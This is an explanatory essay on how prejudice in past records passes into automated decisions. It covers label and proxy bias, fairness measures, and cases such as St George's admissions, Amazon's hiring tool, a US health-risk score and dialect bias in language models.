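# How bias in past records passes into automated decisions, and why it can persist

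## Records, labels and learned decisions

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make decisions about people, or advise the officials and employees who do. Banks use them to judge loan applications, employers to sort candidates, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. More than 60% of the US population lives in a jurisdiction that uses risk assessment tools for pretrial release decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

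Most of these systems get their rules from records. At a bank, for example, a program rather than a person works out from old cases how much two late payments should count against a steady job. If the old cases reflect prejudice, the program may learn that too, and its own decisions are then added to the records from which its successor learns. Critics worry that prejudice could in this way outlive the people who held it, and some worry that law and custom would also change more slowly.

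The basic idea predates the current wave of machine learning. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into three categories, which an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias from technical constraints, and emergent bias from the use of a system. Prejudice in a record is preexisting bias, and a system can learn it even if its designer isn't prejudiced. The categories overlap somewhat when a system produces records that are used to train its successor, because bias that emerged in the first system's use is preexisting bias for the second.

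### How a model learns from labelled cases

The usual method is supervised learning. Each past case has *features*, the recorded facts about a person (income, years in work, earlier convictions), and a *label*, the recorded answer that the model has to predict, such as "hired", "repaid" or "rearrested". Write x for the features of a case and y for its label. Training searches a large family of functions for the function f that makes the average error over all n recorded cases as small as possible:

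average error = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here L is a penalty for each case. In the simplest version, it is 0 when the prediction matches the label and 1 when it does not. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) distinguishes predictions from decisions. A decision rule turns the prediction into an action, for instance by approving everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. An institution can therefore change the threshold without changing the model.

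The formula's only information about the world is the record, so training scores a model by how well it matches the record. Suppose a firm has 200 old job applications labelled "hired" or "rejected", and the manager who decided them rejected ten women whom he would have hired had they been men. A model that matches all his decisions has zero error, while one that accepts those ten women on their merits and matches him everywhere else has ten errors in 200, or 5%. Training therefore favours the prejudiced model. Engineers normally test a model on cases they held back from training, but this test doesn't expose the prejudice, because the same manager labelled those cases too. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, conclude that there is no reason to expect methods designed to fit data to remove the bias in it.

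Minimizing average error can also do harm even when every label is accurate. Chouldechova and Roth imagine a majority group whose children have tutors for the SAT, the American college admission test, take it several times and report only their best score, while children in a minority group take it once. The same score then means different things in the two groups. If one function cannot fit both, the one with the lowest average error will fit the majority, because there are more of them.

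Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text that supplies its own labels. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, and the label is the token that actually came next. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the penalty as −log p, averaged over the passage, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. This produces a base model, which continues text and, according to the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately. *Post-training* then adjusts it. Developers first train it on examples of instructions with good responses. Next, people rank several of its responses to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses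 that the reward model scores highly. The guide credits post-training with solving the misinformation and toxicity of base models. That seems generous, since the rankings are also a record of human judgement. Some training data is also generated by models. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of a model it announced in June 2026, on a mix of internet text, public and private datasets, and such synthetic data.

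### What can be wrong with a record

"Biased data" can mean several different faults, and a remedy for one may not fix another. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with a story about two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles because its data includes too few women, and it improves when she adds more pictures of them. Her colleague has a model that predicts job candidates' suitability from ratings people gave to earlier candidates, and it rates women low. He adds many more examples of women, but nothing changes, because his labels are the raters' opinions and further ratings from the same source carry the same opinions.

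His case may involve *historical bias*, which is unfair treatment or prejudice in the world that is reflected in a record, even if the record is accurate. Suresh and Guttag note that women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018, so an image search for "CEO" in which one result in twenty showed a woman would have matched the facts. Google nonetheless changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

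Biased measurement is a fault in the recording itself. It usually enters through a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for another, as an arrest stands in for a crime. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, the data will make that group look more criminal than it is. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from lending. Credit histories count loans from formal banks, but immigrant communities have historically borrowed more through informal channels, so their records understate how reliably they repaid.

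A sample can also be unrepresentative of the people to whom the model will apply. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite work in which a model trained on ImageNet did worse at recognising, for instance, bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan or India. The smile detector had the same problem. Of the problems described here, this is the one that more data could most plausibly fix.

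*Selective labels* are outcomes that are known only for the people whom an earlier decision selected. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls facing this problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to automate the approval of very small loans. He could check the model's decisions to refuse applicants whom the human loan officers had approved, because repayment data existed for those loans. He couldn't check its decisions to approve applicants whom the officers had refused, because those loans were never made. D'Amour explains that, without further assumptions, the range of possible values for the model's performance relative to the officers widens in proportion to the share of people whom they refused and it would accept. Old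 records therefore provide less evidence about whether a new system is right to be more lenient as the number of extra people it would accept grows.

One way around this is to fit the model to defendants whom judges released and extend it to those they detained, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that there may be kinds of defendant whom no judge ever released. Another is to trust the earlier judges and assume that everyone of those kinds would have offended, but this writes the old decisions into the data as facts. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the judge may have acted on information that never reached the file, so two defendants who look identical in the data, one released and one detained, may have looked different in court.

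### Two senses of the word "bias"

In statistics, bias is a systematic difference between an estimate and the true value. In ordinary speech, it means unfairness towards someone. A forecast that puts every patient's hospital stay one day too short is statistically biased but wrongs no group. More important here, data can be free of statistical bias and still reflect unfairness. Mitchell and colleagues consider the hypothetical case of perfectly measured crime, where crime rates would still reflect objectionable social conditions, including past choices about what counts as a crime.

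*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that purely statistical definitions of fairness leave out both the harm and the social conditions behind it. It cites the Austrian public employment service, which scored job seekers on their prospects. According to Baumann, the system gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support. Even if employers really were slower to hire these people, and the scores were accurate enough to satisfy a statistician, someone who thinks the service exists to help those whom employers pass over would have a serious objection.

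The distinction also explains why correcting a record is contentious. Chouldechova and Roth observe that anyone making a correction must either know how the measurement went wrong or judge what the data would look like in an unbiased world. The correction immediately lowers accuracy against the existing record. Its benefit depends on the belief that the world in the record should not be replicated, and collecting more data of the same kind cannot show whether that belief is right.

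### Measuring unequal treatment

Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness between groups, but studies of courts, lenders and benefit offices mostly use three. The invented numbers below describe a lender whose model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying at either 80% or 20%, and who approves the applicants at 80%.

| | Group A (100 applicants) | Group B (100 applicants) |
|---|---|---|
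| Score 80%, approved | 50, of whom 40 would repay | 20, of whom 16 would repay |
| Score 20%, refused | 50, of whom 10 would repay | 80, of whom 16 would repay |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 32 = 50% |
| Approved, among those who would not repay | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 68 = about 6% |

The *false positive rate* is the share of people with a negative true outcome for whom the model predicts a positive one. It is 20% in group A and about 6% in group B. For a loan, a false positive favors the applicant. In criminal justice, the "positive" outcome is usually rearrest, so a false positive is a person the model wrongly marks as dangerous, and a high rate is a burden on the group.

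The *equal-opportunity gap* is the difference between groups in how often people who merit a positive decision receive it. Here, 80% of creditworthy applicants from group A get a loan, compared with 50% from group B, so the gap is 30 percentage points.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and the model is perfectly calibrated. In each group, exactly 80% of the people it scored at 80% would repay (40 of 50, and 16 of 20), as would exactly 20% of those it scored at 20%. The lender can therefore truthfully claim that a score means the same thing in both groups. A critic can still object, correctly, that good borrowers in group B fare much worse. Better engineering does not generally resolve this dispute. Chouldechova and Roth report a proof that, except in trivial settings, no model can equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and the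 reliability of its positive predictions across groups at the same time.

All of these measures are calculated as if the label were correct. The table can include what refused applicants would have done only because its numbers are invented; a real lender has selective labels and would have to leave that row blank. If the record misses informal repayments in group B, a model that is perfectly calibrated to the record can still underestimate how often people in that group repay. Random mistakes in the label also distort these measures. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that noise in recorded diagnoses raises a model's measured error without necessarily showing that its actual performance is worse.

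### Copying, persistence and stagnation

People who debate these systems in public tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The claims are that the systems copy bias from records into decisions, that the bias persists, and that it causes *stagnation*, meaning that norms or law change more slowly, or stop changing, because decisions are still based on old records.

The claim that a model copies the bias in past decisions concerns one model and one record. Even then, copying is not certain, because the zero-error model in the hiring example is an ideal, and in some settings a model treats a group better the more biased the past decision-maker was against it.

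Bias that a model copies from past records can disappear within a year if the owner replaces the model or retrains it on better records. Institutions also deliberately make some records expire. Mitchell and colleagues mention a pretrial tool whose designers set a time limit after which an old failure to appear in court no longer counts against a defendant, and American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years. But feedback loops, in which a system's decisions shape the data from which it or its successor learns, can make bias last longer. Baumann writes that such loops can reinforce bias, amplify it or occasionally mitigate it. Chouldechova and Roth found in 2018 that most models of these long-run effects gave brittle forecasts, which changed with the models' assumptions.

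Stagnation is a larger claim than persistent bias, since one lender's prejudice can last for decades while the legislature rewrites credit law. To show that automation slowed a change, one must also estimate how fast the change would have happened without it, and the alternative is rarely free of old rules and judgments. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an office would do if it had no model. In American housing assistance, that means manual priority categories, some of which enforce an old distinction between the deserving and undeserving poor. The comparison is hard to make. In New Jersey, pretrial detention fell sharply after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment, but Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of such tools are difficult to separate from those of wider reform movements. Stagnation can also occur without prejudice against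 a group. A system that applied an outdated tenancy rule to every tenant alike would show no gap on any of the measures above, but it could still help keep the rule in place.

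## How a model copies bias from past decisions

### Predicting the decision itself

The most direct way to copy a prejudiced decision-maker is to train a model with that person's decisions as the labels. St George's Hospital Medical School in London did something very close to this in the 1980s. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the school's admissions assessors, had begun writing a program to do the first sift of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school received about 2,500 applications a year, rejected three-quarters of them on the written form alone, and made offers to about 70% of the people it interviewed, so most rejections happened at the first sift. Franglen wanted to save time and hoped to make the process more consistent.

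He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote rules to imitate their choices, and adjusted the rules until the results matched, rather than training a model in the modern sense. In 1979 the program and the assessors both graded the applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95% of the time. The school's administrators took this as proof that the program could replace people, and by 1982 it was screening every application. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that the application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could cost an applicant 15 points, and that women lost three points on average.

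Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls seeing the effect on a single applicant. In November 1986, when he was a senior lecturer at the school, he asked the administrator running the program to enter the same candidate first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37. Higher scores were worse, so the man would have got an interview and the woman would not. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports.

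Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or origin. Hansard's *St. George's medical school* (1988) records that the school accepted that the allegations were proven. Staff had already raised the problem internally, but Franglen defended the program to a committee on the grounds that his rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference.

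According to the editorial, the program added no new bias and only reflected existing bias. That is plausible, but the rate of agreement between the program and the panel cannot establish it. If they disagreed about 5 to 10% of roughly 2,000 applicants, that is 100 to 200 people a year, more than the 60 who may have lost an interview. The program could therefore have been somewhat more or less biased than the panel.

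Human assessors at other medical schools were capable of the same bias. St George's admitted a larger share of students with non-European names than most London medical schools did (12%, against 5% at Westminster). *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990, after St George's had revised its procedures. Allowing for qualifications and some other differences, applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, and a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. St George's used Franglen's program for four years, although IEEE Spectrum writes that it ensured the assessors' biases would be replayed "in perpetuity". The program's written rules gave the Commission unusually clear evidence of discrimination.

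Amazon's recruiting tool is a less well documented case. The account in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) comes from five anonymous people who knew the project. From 2014, a team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, to rate candidates from one to five stars. The models learned from résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. They gave little weight to skills common among applicants, such as knowing various programming languages, and favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They also marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

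Dastin does not report what the label was, so it is unclear whether the models copied sexist recruiters. If the models rated new résumés by their resemblance to old ones, they would have preferred men because most past applicants were men, even if every recruiter had been fair. If the label was whether Amazon hired the person, the models could also have learned the recruiters' own preferences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies the case as historical bias, which fits either explanation.

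Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, both because of the gender bias and because the tool recommended unqualified people and gave nearly random results. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Nobody has shown that a particular woman lost a job because of the tool.

### Predicting a biased proxy

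A developer can avoid copying past opinions by training the model to predict what later happened to people, such as whether they fell ill or repaid a loan. This works only if the recorded outcome measures what the institution cares about, and measures it equally well for everyone.

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one widely used tool gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital, along with their medical records and insurance claims. The tool used data from the previous year's claims, including age, sex, diagnoses,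 medications and costs, but it did not use race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. To simulate a tool without this gap, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above that percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the proportion of patients above the cutoff who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

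The tool's scores were nonetheless close to calibrated for cost, the label it was trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The bias arose because cost related to illness differently in the two groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All of them had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that standard validation cannot detect this, because it checks predictions only against the proxy, which here is cost.

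To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, excluding race from each, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
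| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each label seems reasonable, and the models differ only modestly in how much cost or illness they capture. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles between the top and bottom rows. Doctors' discretion made far less difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those the hospital enrolled, compared with 18.3% if it had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

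The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then switched to a label that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or the training process, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap, but it helped that the hospital already had a better label. Diagnoses are also imperfect, because people who see doctors less often may have unrecorded conditions. But the laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes. A lender has no similar test for the creditworthiness of someone it refused.

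### Removing the protected attribute

As a precaution, developers can delete attributes protected by discrimination law, such as race and sex, from the data, but other features often carry much of the same information. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) discusses deleting protected attributes under the name "fairness through unawareness". Franglen wrote rules for his program to infer race from names and birthplaces, but a trained model can use such correlations without anyone intending it.

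Suppose two groups of 100 applicants are equally qualified, and past officials approved 60 people from group A and 40 from group B. A developer deletes group membership from the records but keeps each applicant's district. In group A, 90 people live in the north and 10 in the south, while in group B, 10 live in the north and 90 in the south. If officials approved each group at the same rate in both districts, they approved 54 + 4 = 58 of the 100 northerners and 6 + 36 = 42 of the 100 southerners. A model trained on these records learns a gap of 16 percentage points between the districts, nearly as large as the original 20-point gap between the groups.

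Deleting the district as well may not help much if names, schools or hobbies remain. Loftus and three colleagues observed in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that an address often predicts race fairly accurately, and that a person's vocabulary can reveal gender or upbringing. Kusner and Loftus add that even plainly relevant facts can reflect bias. A parole model might reasonably use the number of previous offences, but that number partly reflects past policing. The developer then has to either keep biased data or discard most of the data that makes prediction possible.

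Amazon edited its models to treat "women's" and similar terms neutrally. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that the models then used other proxies for gender. Dastin's sources said only that the change did not rule this out.

Deleting race from the health tool's data almost entirely failed to address the problem, because the label was lower for Black patients than for other patients with the same illnesses. A model could therefore understate Black patients' needs without inferring their race. Deleting race also makes discrimination harder to find. *A Blot on the Profession* pointed out that nobody could compare medical schools' acceptance rates across ethnic groups while the application form didn't ask about ethnicity, and the Commission recommended adding the question.

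### How a disparity can grow

A model's output can also show a larger disparity than its training data, which researchers call amplification. The simplest cause is a threshold. Suppose a model's only input is membership in one of the same two equally qualified groups, whose past approval rates were 60% and 40%. The model correctly predicts a 60% chance of approval for each member of group A and 40% for each member of group B. If the institution approves everyone above 50%, it approves all of group A and nobody in group B, which widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 100.

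This result scores higher on the usual measure of accuracy than keeping the gap at its original size. Approving all of A and none of B matches 60% of the past decisions, while approving a random 60% of A and a random 40% of B would match only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Removing the group label from the data would not prevent amplification. With the districts from the earlier example, the institution would approve everyone in the north and nobody in the south, so it would approve 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

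The effect depends on the threshold and on what other information the model has. A threshold of 30% would approve everybody, and the gap would disappear. If the data included qualifications that explained most of the officials' decisions, far fewer cases would depend on group membership. A model is therefore most likely to amplify bias in this way when it has little relevant information about individuals.

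*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao et al., 2017) showed that a family of models called conditional random fields amplified the gender bias in the data they learned from. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found that the measure used in that work mixed different kinds of amplification together and did not allow for groups of different sizes. It proposed a measure that distinguishes between a model that predicts a task from group membership and one that predicts group membership from the task.

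Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, used the new measure in controlled experiments on image recognition. They randomly divided the categories in standard image collections into positive and negative, and created two artificial groups by inverting some of the images. This let them control how strongly inversion correlated with the label. The models consistently amplified the bias when the correlation was partial. There was no bias to amplify when the correlation was zero, and no room for it to grow when the correlation was perfect.

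The models seem to have amplified the bias because it is easier to recognise that an image is inverted than to recognise, say, a particular animal. Early in training they relied on inversion and amplification was strong, but it declined as they learned to recognise the objects. When Hall and colleagues made the label easy to recognise and the group hard, the models dampened the bias early in training. Networks that were too small amplified it more, probably because they could use only the easy feature, though very large ones could amplify it too. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. These were two-way image tasks with artificial groups, so the precise patterns may not carry over to loans or job applications. But they fit the threshold example, the extreme case in which a model can recognise only group membership.

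Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, traced some amplification to another cause, a training method that gives too much weight to weakly predictive features when data are scarce. They reduced this amplification without harming accuracy by selecting features more carefully, but could not remove all the bias without making the model less accurate, as in the choice between 60% and 52% above. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) shows mathematically, for a simplified regression model, that amplification can occur even when the two groups are the same size.

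When a group is scarce in the training data, bias can get worse because a model may learn the majority's patterns long before the minority's. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, trained a network on images of which about 3% belonged to the minority. Starting from a version fitted to the majority alone, the network needed an average of 469 more passes through the data to reach the version that fitted everyone. The two versions' parameters differed by only about 0.6%. An engineer who stopped after a few hundred passes, which the paper describes as a standard amount, could easily have missed the difference. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) describes how this can happen in automated marking. When the training data includes few pupils who are still learning English, a model tends to give them more undeserved low scores and everyone else more undeserved high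 scores, which widens the gap in marks.

### When the bias reverses

Lawyers and computer scientists often summarise the danger as "bias in, bias out". Rambachan and Roth (2020) tested this slogan in *Bias In, Bias Out?* using a mathematical model of police searches, and found that the opposite can be true.

In their model, an officer sees a pedestrian's recorded characteristics X (such as age and location), race R (1 for African Americans, 0 for white people), and other information U that never enters the record, such as the person's behaviour. Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer, and each search costs c. The officer also gets an extra payoff τ (tau) from searching an African American. The officer therefore searches whenever

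probability of carrying contraband, given X, U and R ≥ c − τ × R

The officer applies the threshold c to white pedestrians and the lower threshold c − τ to African Americans, so a larger τ means a more biased officer. A data scientist later trains a model on the resulting records. These include X and R but not U, and they contain a search result only for people the officer searched.

Consider 100 African American pedestrians whose recorded data are identical. Half look suspicious to an officer, and 20% of these carry contraband, compared with 4% of the other half. An unbiased officer searches people whose chance of carrying contraband is above 10%, and so searches only the suspicious half. A biased officer who lowers that threshold by 8 percentage points for this group, to 2%, searches everyone.

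| | Unbiased officer | Biased officer |
|---|---|---|
| People searched | 50 | 100 |
| People found with contraband | 10 | 12 |
| Prediction if the label is the search result, among those searched | 20% | 12% |
| Prediction if the label is the decision to search | 50% | 100% |
| Prediction if unsearched people count as innocent | 10% | 12% |

A model that learns from search results predicts a risk of 20% from the unbiased officer's data and 12% from the biased officer's. This is called bias reversal. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that, for African Americans with any given recorded characteristics, the predicted risk never rises as τ rises and usually falls, while predictions for white people stay the same. This is because a higher τ lowers the officer's threshold for searching African Americans, which adds people who are less risky than those already being searched and so lowers the average.

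Suppose that white pedestrians divide into the same two halves, with the same rates of contraband. The biased officer searches only the suspicious white people, so the model predicts a contraband rate of 20% for white pedestrians and 12% for African Americans, although the true rate in both groups is 12%. Under an automated rule to search anyone with a predicted rate above 15%, officers would search every white pedestrian and no African Americans.

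If the label is instead the officer's decision, the predicted chance of a search rises from 50% to 100% as the officer becomes more biased. This is bias inheritance (Theorem 2 in the paper's February 2020 manuscript and Theorem 3 in the published version). It matches what happened at St George's, where the assessors' choices were the target. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring software commonly use human decisions as labels.

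Bias inheritance also occurs when a data scientist fills gaps in the record by treating unsearched people as innocent. The unbiased officer never finds the two people carrying contraband in the unsuspicious half, so the prediction is 10%. The biased officer finds them, which raises the prediction to 12%. The prediction for white pedestrians stays at 10%, so two equally law-abiding groups look different. According to the paper, this way of filling gaps is common in certain medical applications. A developer might, for example, count untested patients as healthy.

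Reversal can also happen when prejudice leads to fewer records. A manager who holds African American applicants to a higher standard hires fewer of them, but those hired tend to be better in ways that their files don't show. A model trained on employees' performance then predicts that African Americans will do well, and recommends more of them than it would have if the manager had been fair. These predictions are statistically biased because they overestimate the typical African American applicant, but they favour the group that the manager disfavoured. Similarly, a manager who lowered the standard to help a group could cause a model to underrate that group.

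Rambachan and Roth also ran a simulation with New York City's records of street stops from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than four million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only stops that led to a search, hid the officer's stated reason for the stop to serve as U, and deleted the results of some searches to simulate officers with different degrees of bias. As the simulated bias increased, the model trained on search results placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the other two models placed more. The simulation shows that the effect can appear in realistic data with many features, but because the researchers built the selection process themselves, it does not show that models trained on New York's actual records would favour African Americans.

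Removing race from such a model changes nothing if race can be predicted perfectly from the other features, so a model without race as an input can still show bias reversal. If race can be predicted only partly, removing it can shift the gap between the groups in either direction. Knowing that a feature is a proxy for race is therefore not enough to tell whether the model will treat the group worse.

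The reversal depends on information that the officer sees but does not record. If the files noted who looked suspicious, the model would predict 20% for those people whichever officer had made the searches. The biased officer's extra searches would produce a separate prediction of 4% for everyone else, without lowering the 20%. The theorem also assumes what economists call taste-based discrimination, in which the decision-maker estimates risk properly but acts as if searching one group brought an extra benefit. The result can survive random errors in the officer's estimates, but it might change if the officer relies on a false stereotype.

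The assumption that the outcome is measured without bias is the most likely to fail in practice. An officer who plants evidence on African Americans, or ignores what he finds on white people, violates it. A hospital that uses spending to measure illness also violates it, as does a police force that uses arrests to measure crime. Even where all the assumptions hold, Theorem 1 describes only how predictions change as the earlier decision-maker becomes more biased, so a model can move in a group's favour and still treat it unfairly.

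## What language models take from prejudiced and outdated text

The programs at St George's and Amazon were based on old applications and decisions. A language model learns mostly from news, novels, forum posts and other prose that wasn't written to make decisions about people. It can still pick up prejudice, because this prose contains patterns in the words people use to describe different groups.

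### From word counts to verdicts

Words that appear near the same other words tend to have related meanings. Word embeddings, a technique older than today's chatbots, use this pattern. A program gives every word in a large body of text a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, then adjusts the lists until words with similar neighbours have similar numbers. "Nurse" ends up close to "hospital". If writers mention nurses with "she" more often than with "he", "nurse" also ends up closer to "she" than to "he".

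*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), by Bolukbasi and four colleagues, took its title from an analogy produced by embeddings built from Google News articles. A year later Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted a psychological test of human associations to embeddings built from web text. They found that European American names lay closer to pleasant words than African American names did, and that the more women worked in an occupation, the closer its name lay to female words. The same arithmetic produced both results, although the first reflects a prejudice and the second is largely a fact about the labour market.

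A modern language model predicts the next token, so an association shows up as a difference in probabilities. For example, a model might give the word "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after a description of one person and 0.2% after a description of another. A small difference can change a decision if an official asks the model a question with two possible answers and takes the more probable one. If the model gives "convicted" 51% and "acquitted" 49%, the official will get "convicted" every time. The 50% threshold in the earlier example similarly turned a modest gap between groups into a total one.

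### Judging people by dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) looks for such shifts in how models respond to African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The study adapts the "matched guise" method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers. It gives a model a tweet in African American English ("I be so happy") or its standard American equivalent ("I am so happy"), inside a prompt such as "a person who says this tends to be". The prompt never mentions race, so dialect serves as a proxy for it.

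They used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, plus 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, because in real life people who speak differently often also talk about different things. For the pairs, the association between a word x and the dialect is essentially

average of log [ P(x after the African American English text) ÷ P(x after the standard text) ]

A positive score means the dialect makes the word more likely. The tests covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

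The words came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 in which Americans picked the adjectives they thought best described various ethnic groups. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", all among the top five that people chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. On average, the models' adjectives were more negative than those in any of the human studies. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing cannot explain it.

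Next, Hofmann and colleagues asked the models to match speakers to occupations. The jobs with the weakest links to the dialect included psychologist, professor and economist, while those with the strongest included cook, soldier and guard. Across the occupations, the strength of the link accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige.

In two sets of hypothetical trials, the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% of cases with standard English. Every model tested for convictions showed the gap, and so did every model except T5 in sentencing. T5 was not tested for convictions because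 its vocabulary lacked the necessary words. The difference between the dialects is more informative than the rates themselves. Real courts don't convict people on a tweet alone, so the rates don't predict how the models would handle a full case file, which other researchers have tested.

The models' prejudice resembles attitudes from the 1930s, but it may have come from newer text. The experiment doesn't show that the models learned it from 1930s books. Developers trained these models largely on text scraped from the web, and Hofmann and colleagues point to a much more recent source, the mock dialect that people write online to ridicule Black speakers.

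### What human feedback changed

The models' answers were far more positive when the prompts explicitly named African Americans. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether post-training caused this by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback, with its successor, GPT-3.5. They scored the top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
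|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is large, and the change in the second is too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between what the model outputs about a named group and how it rates that group's speech therefore grew. This comparison covers only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways. But larger models also showed less open prejudice and more prejudice against the dialect, even though they processed the dialect better.

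Hofmann and colleagues suggest that models remain prejudiced against dialects because the usual collections of ratings contain no examples that would teach them to treat two dialects alike. The web is full of open racism too, but developers filter it out, and the people who rate responses mark it down. Some stages of training may even increase the prejudice against dialects. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite research in which automated quality filters disproportionately removed African American language from training data and reward models tended to score it lower.

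Newer models have the same problem. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 35 short texts written in both dialects. On average, the models judged the tone professional 77 percentage points less often when the text was in African American English. They might have been accurately reporting what many employers regard as professional, but their judgements of whether to hire the writer are harder to excuse. All 19 gave a positive answer less often for African American English, by 31 points on average, and the gap was statistically significant in 14 of them.

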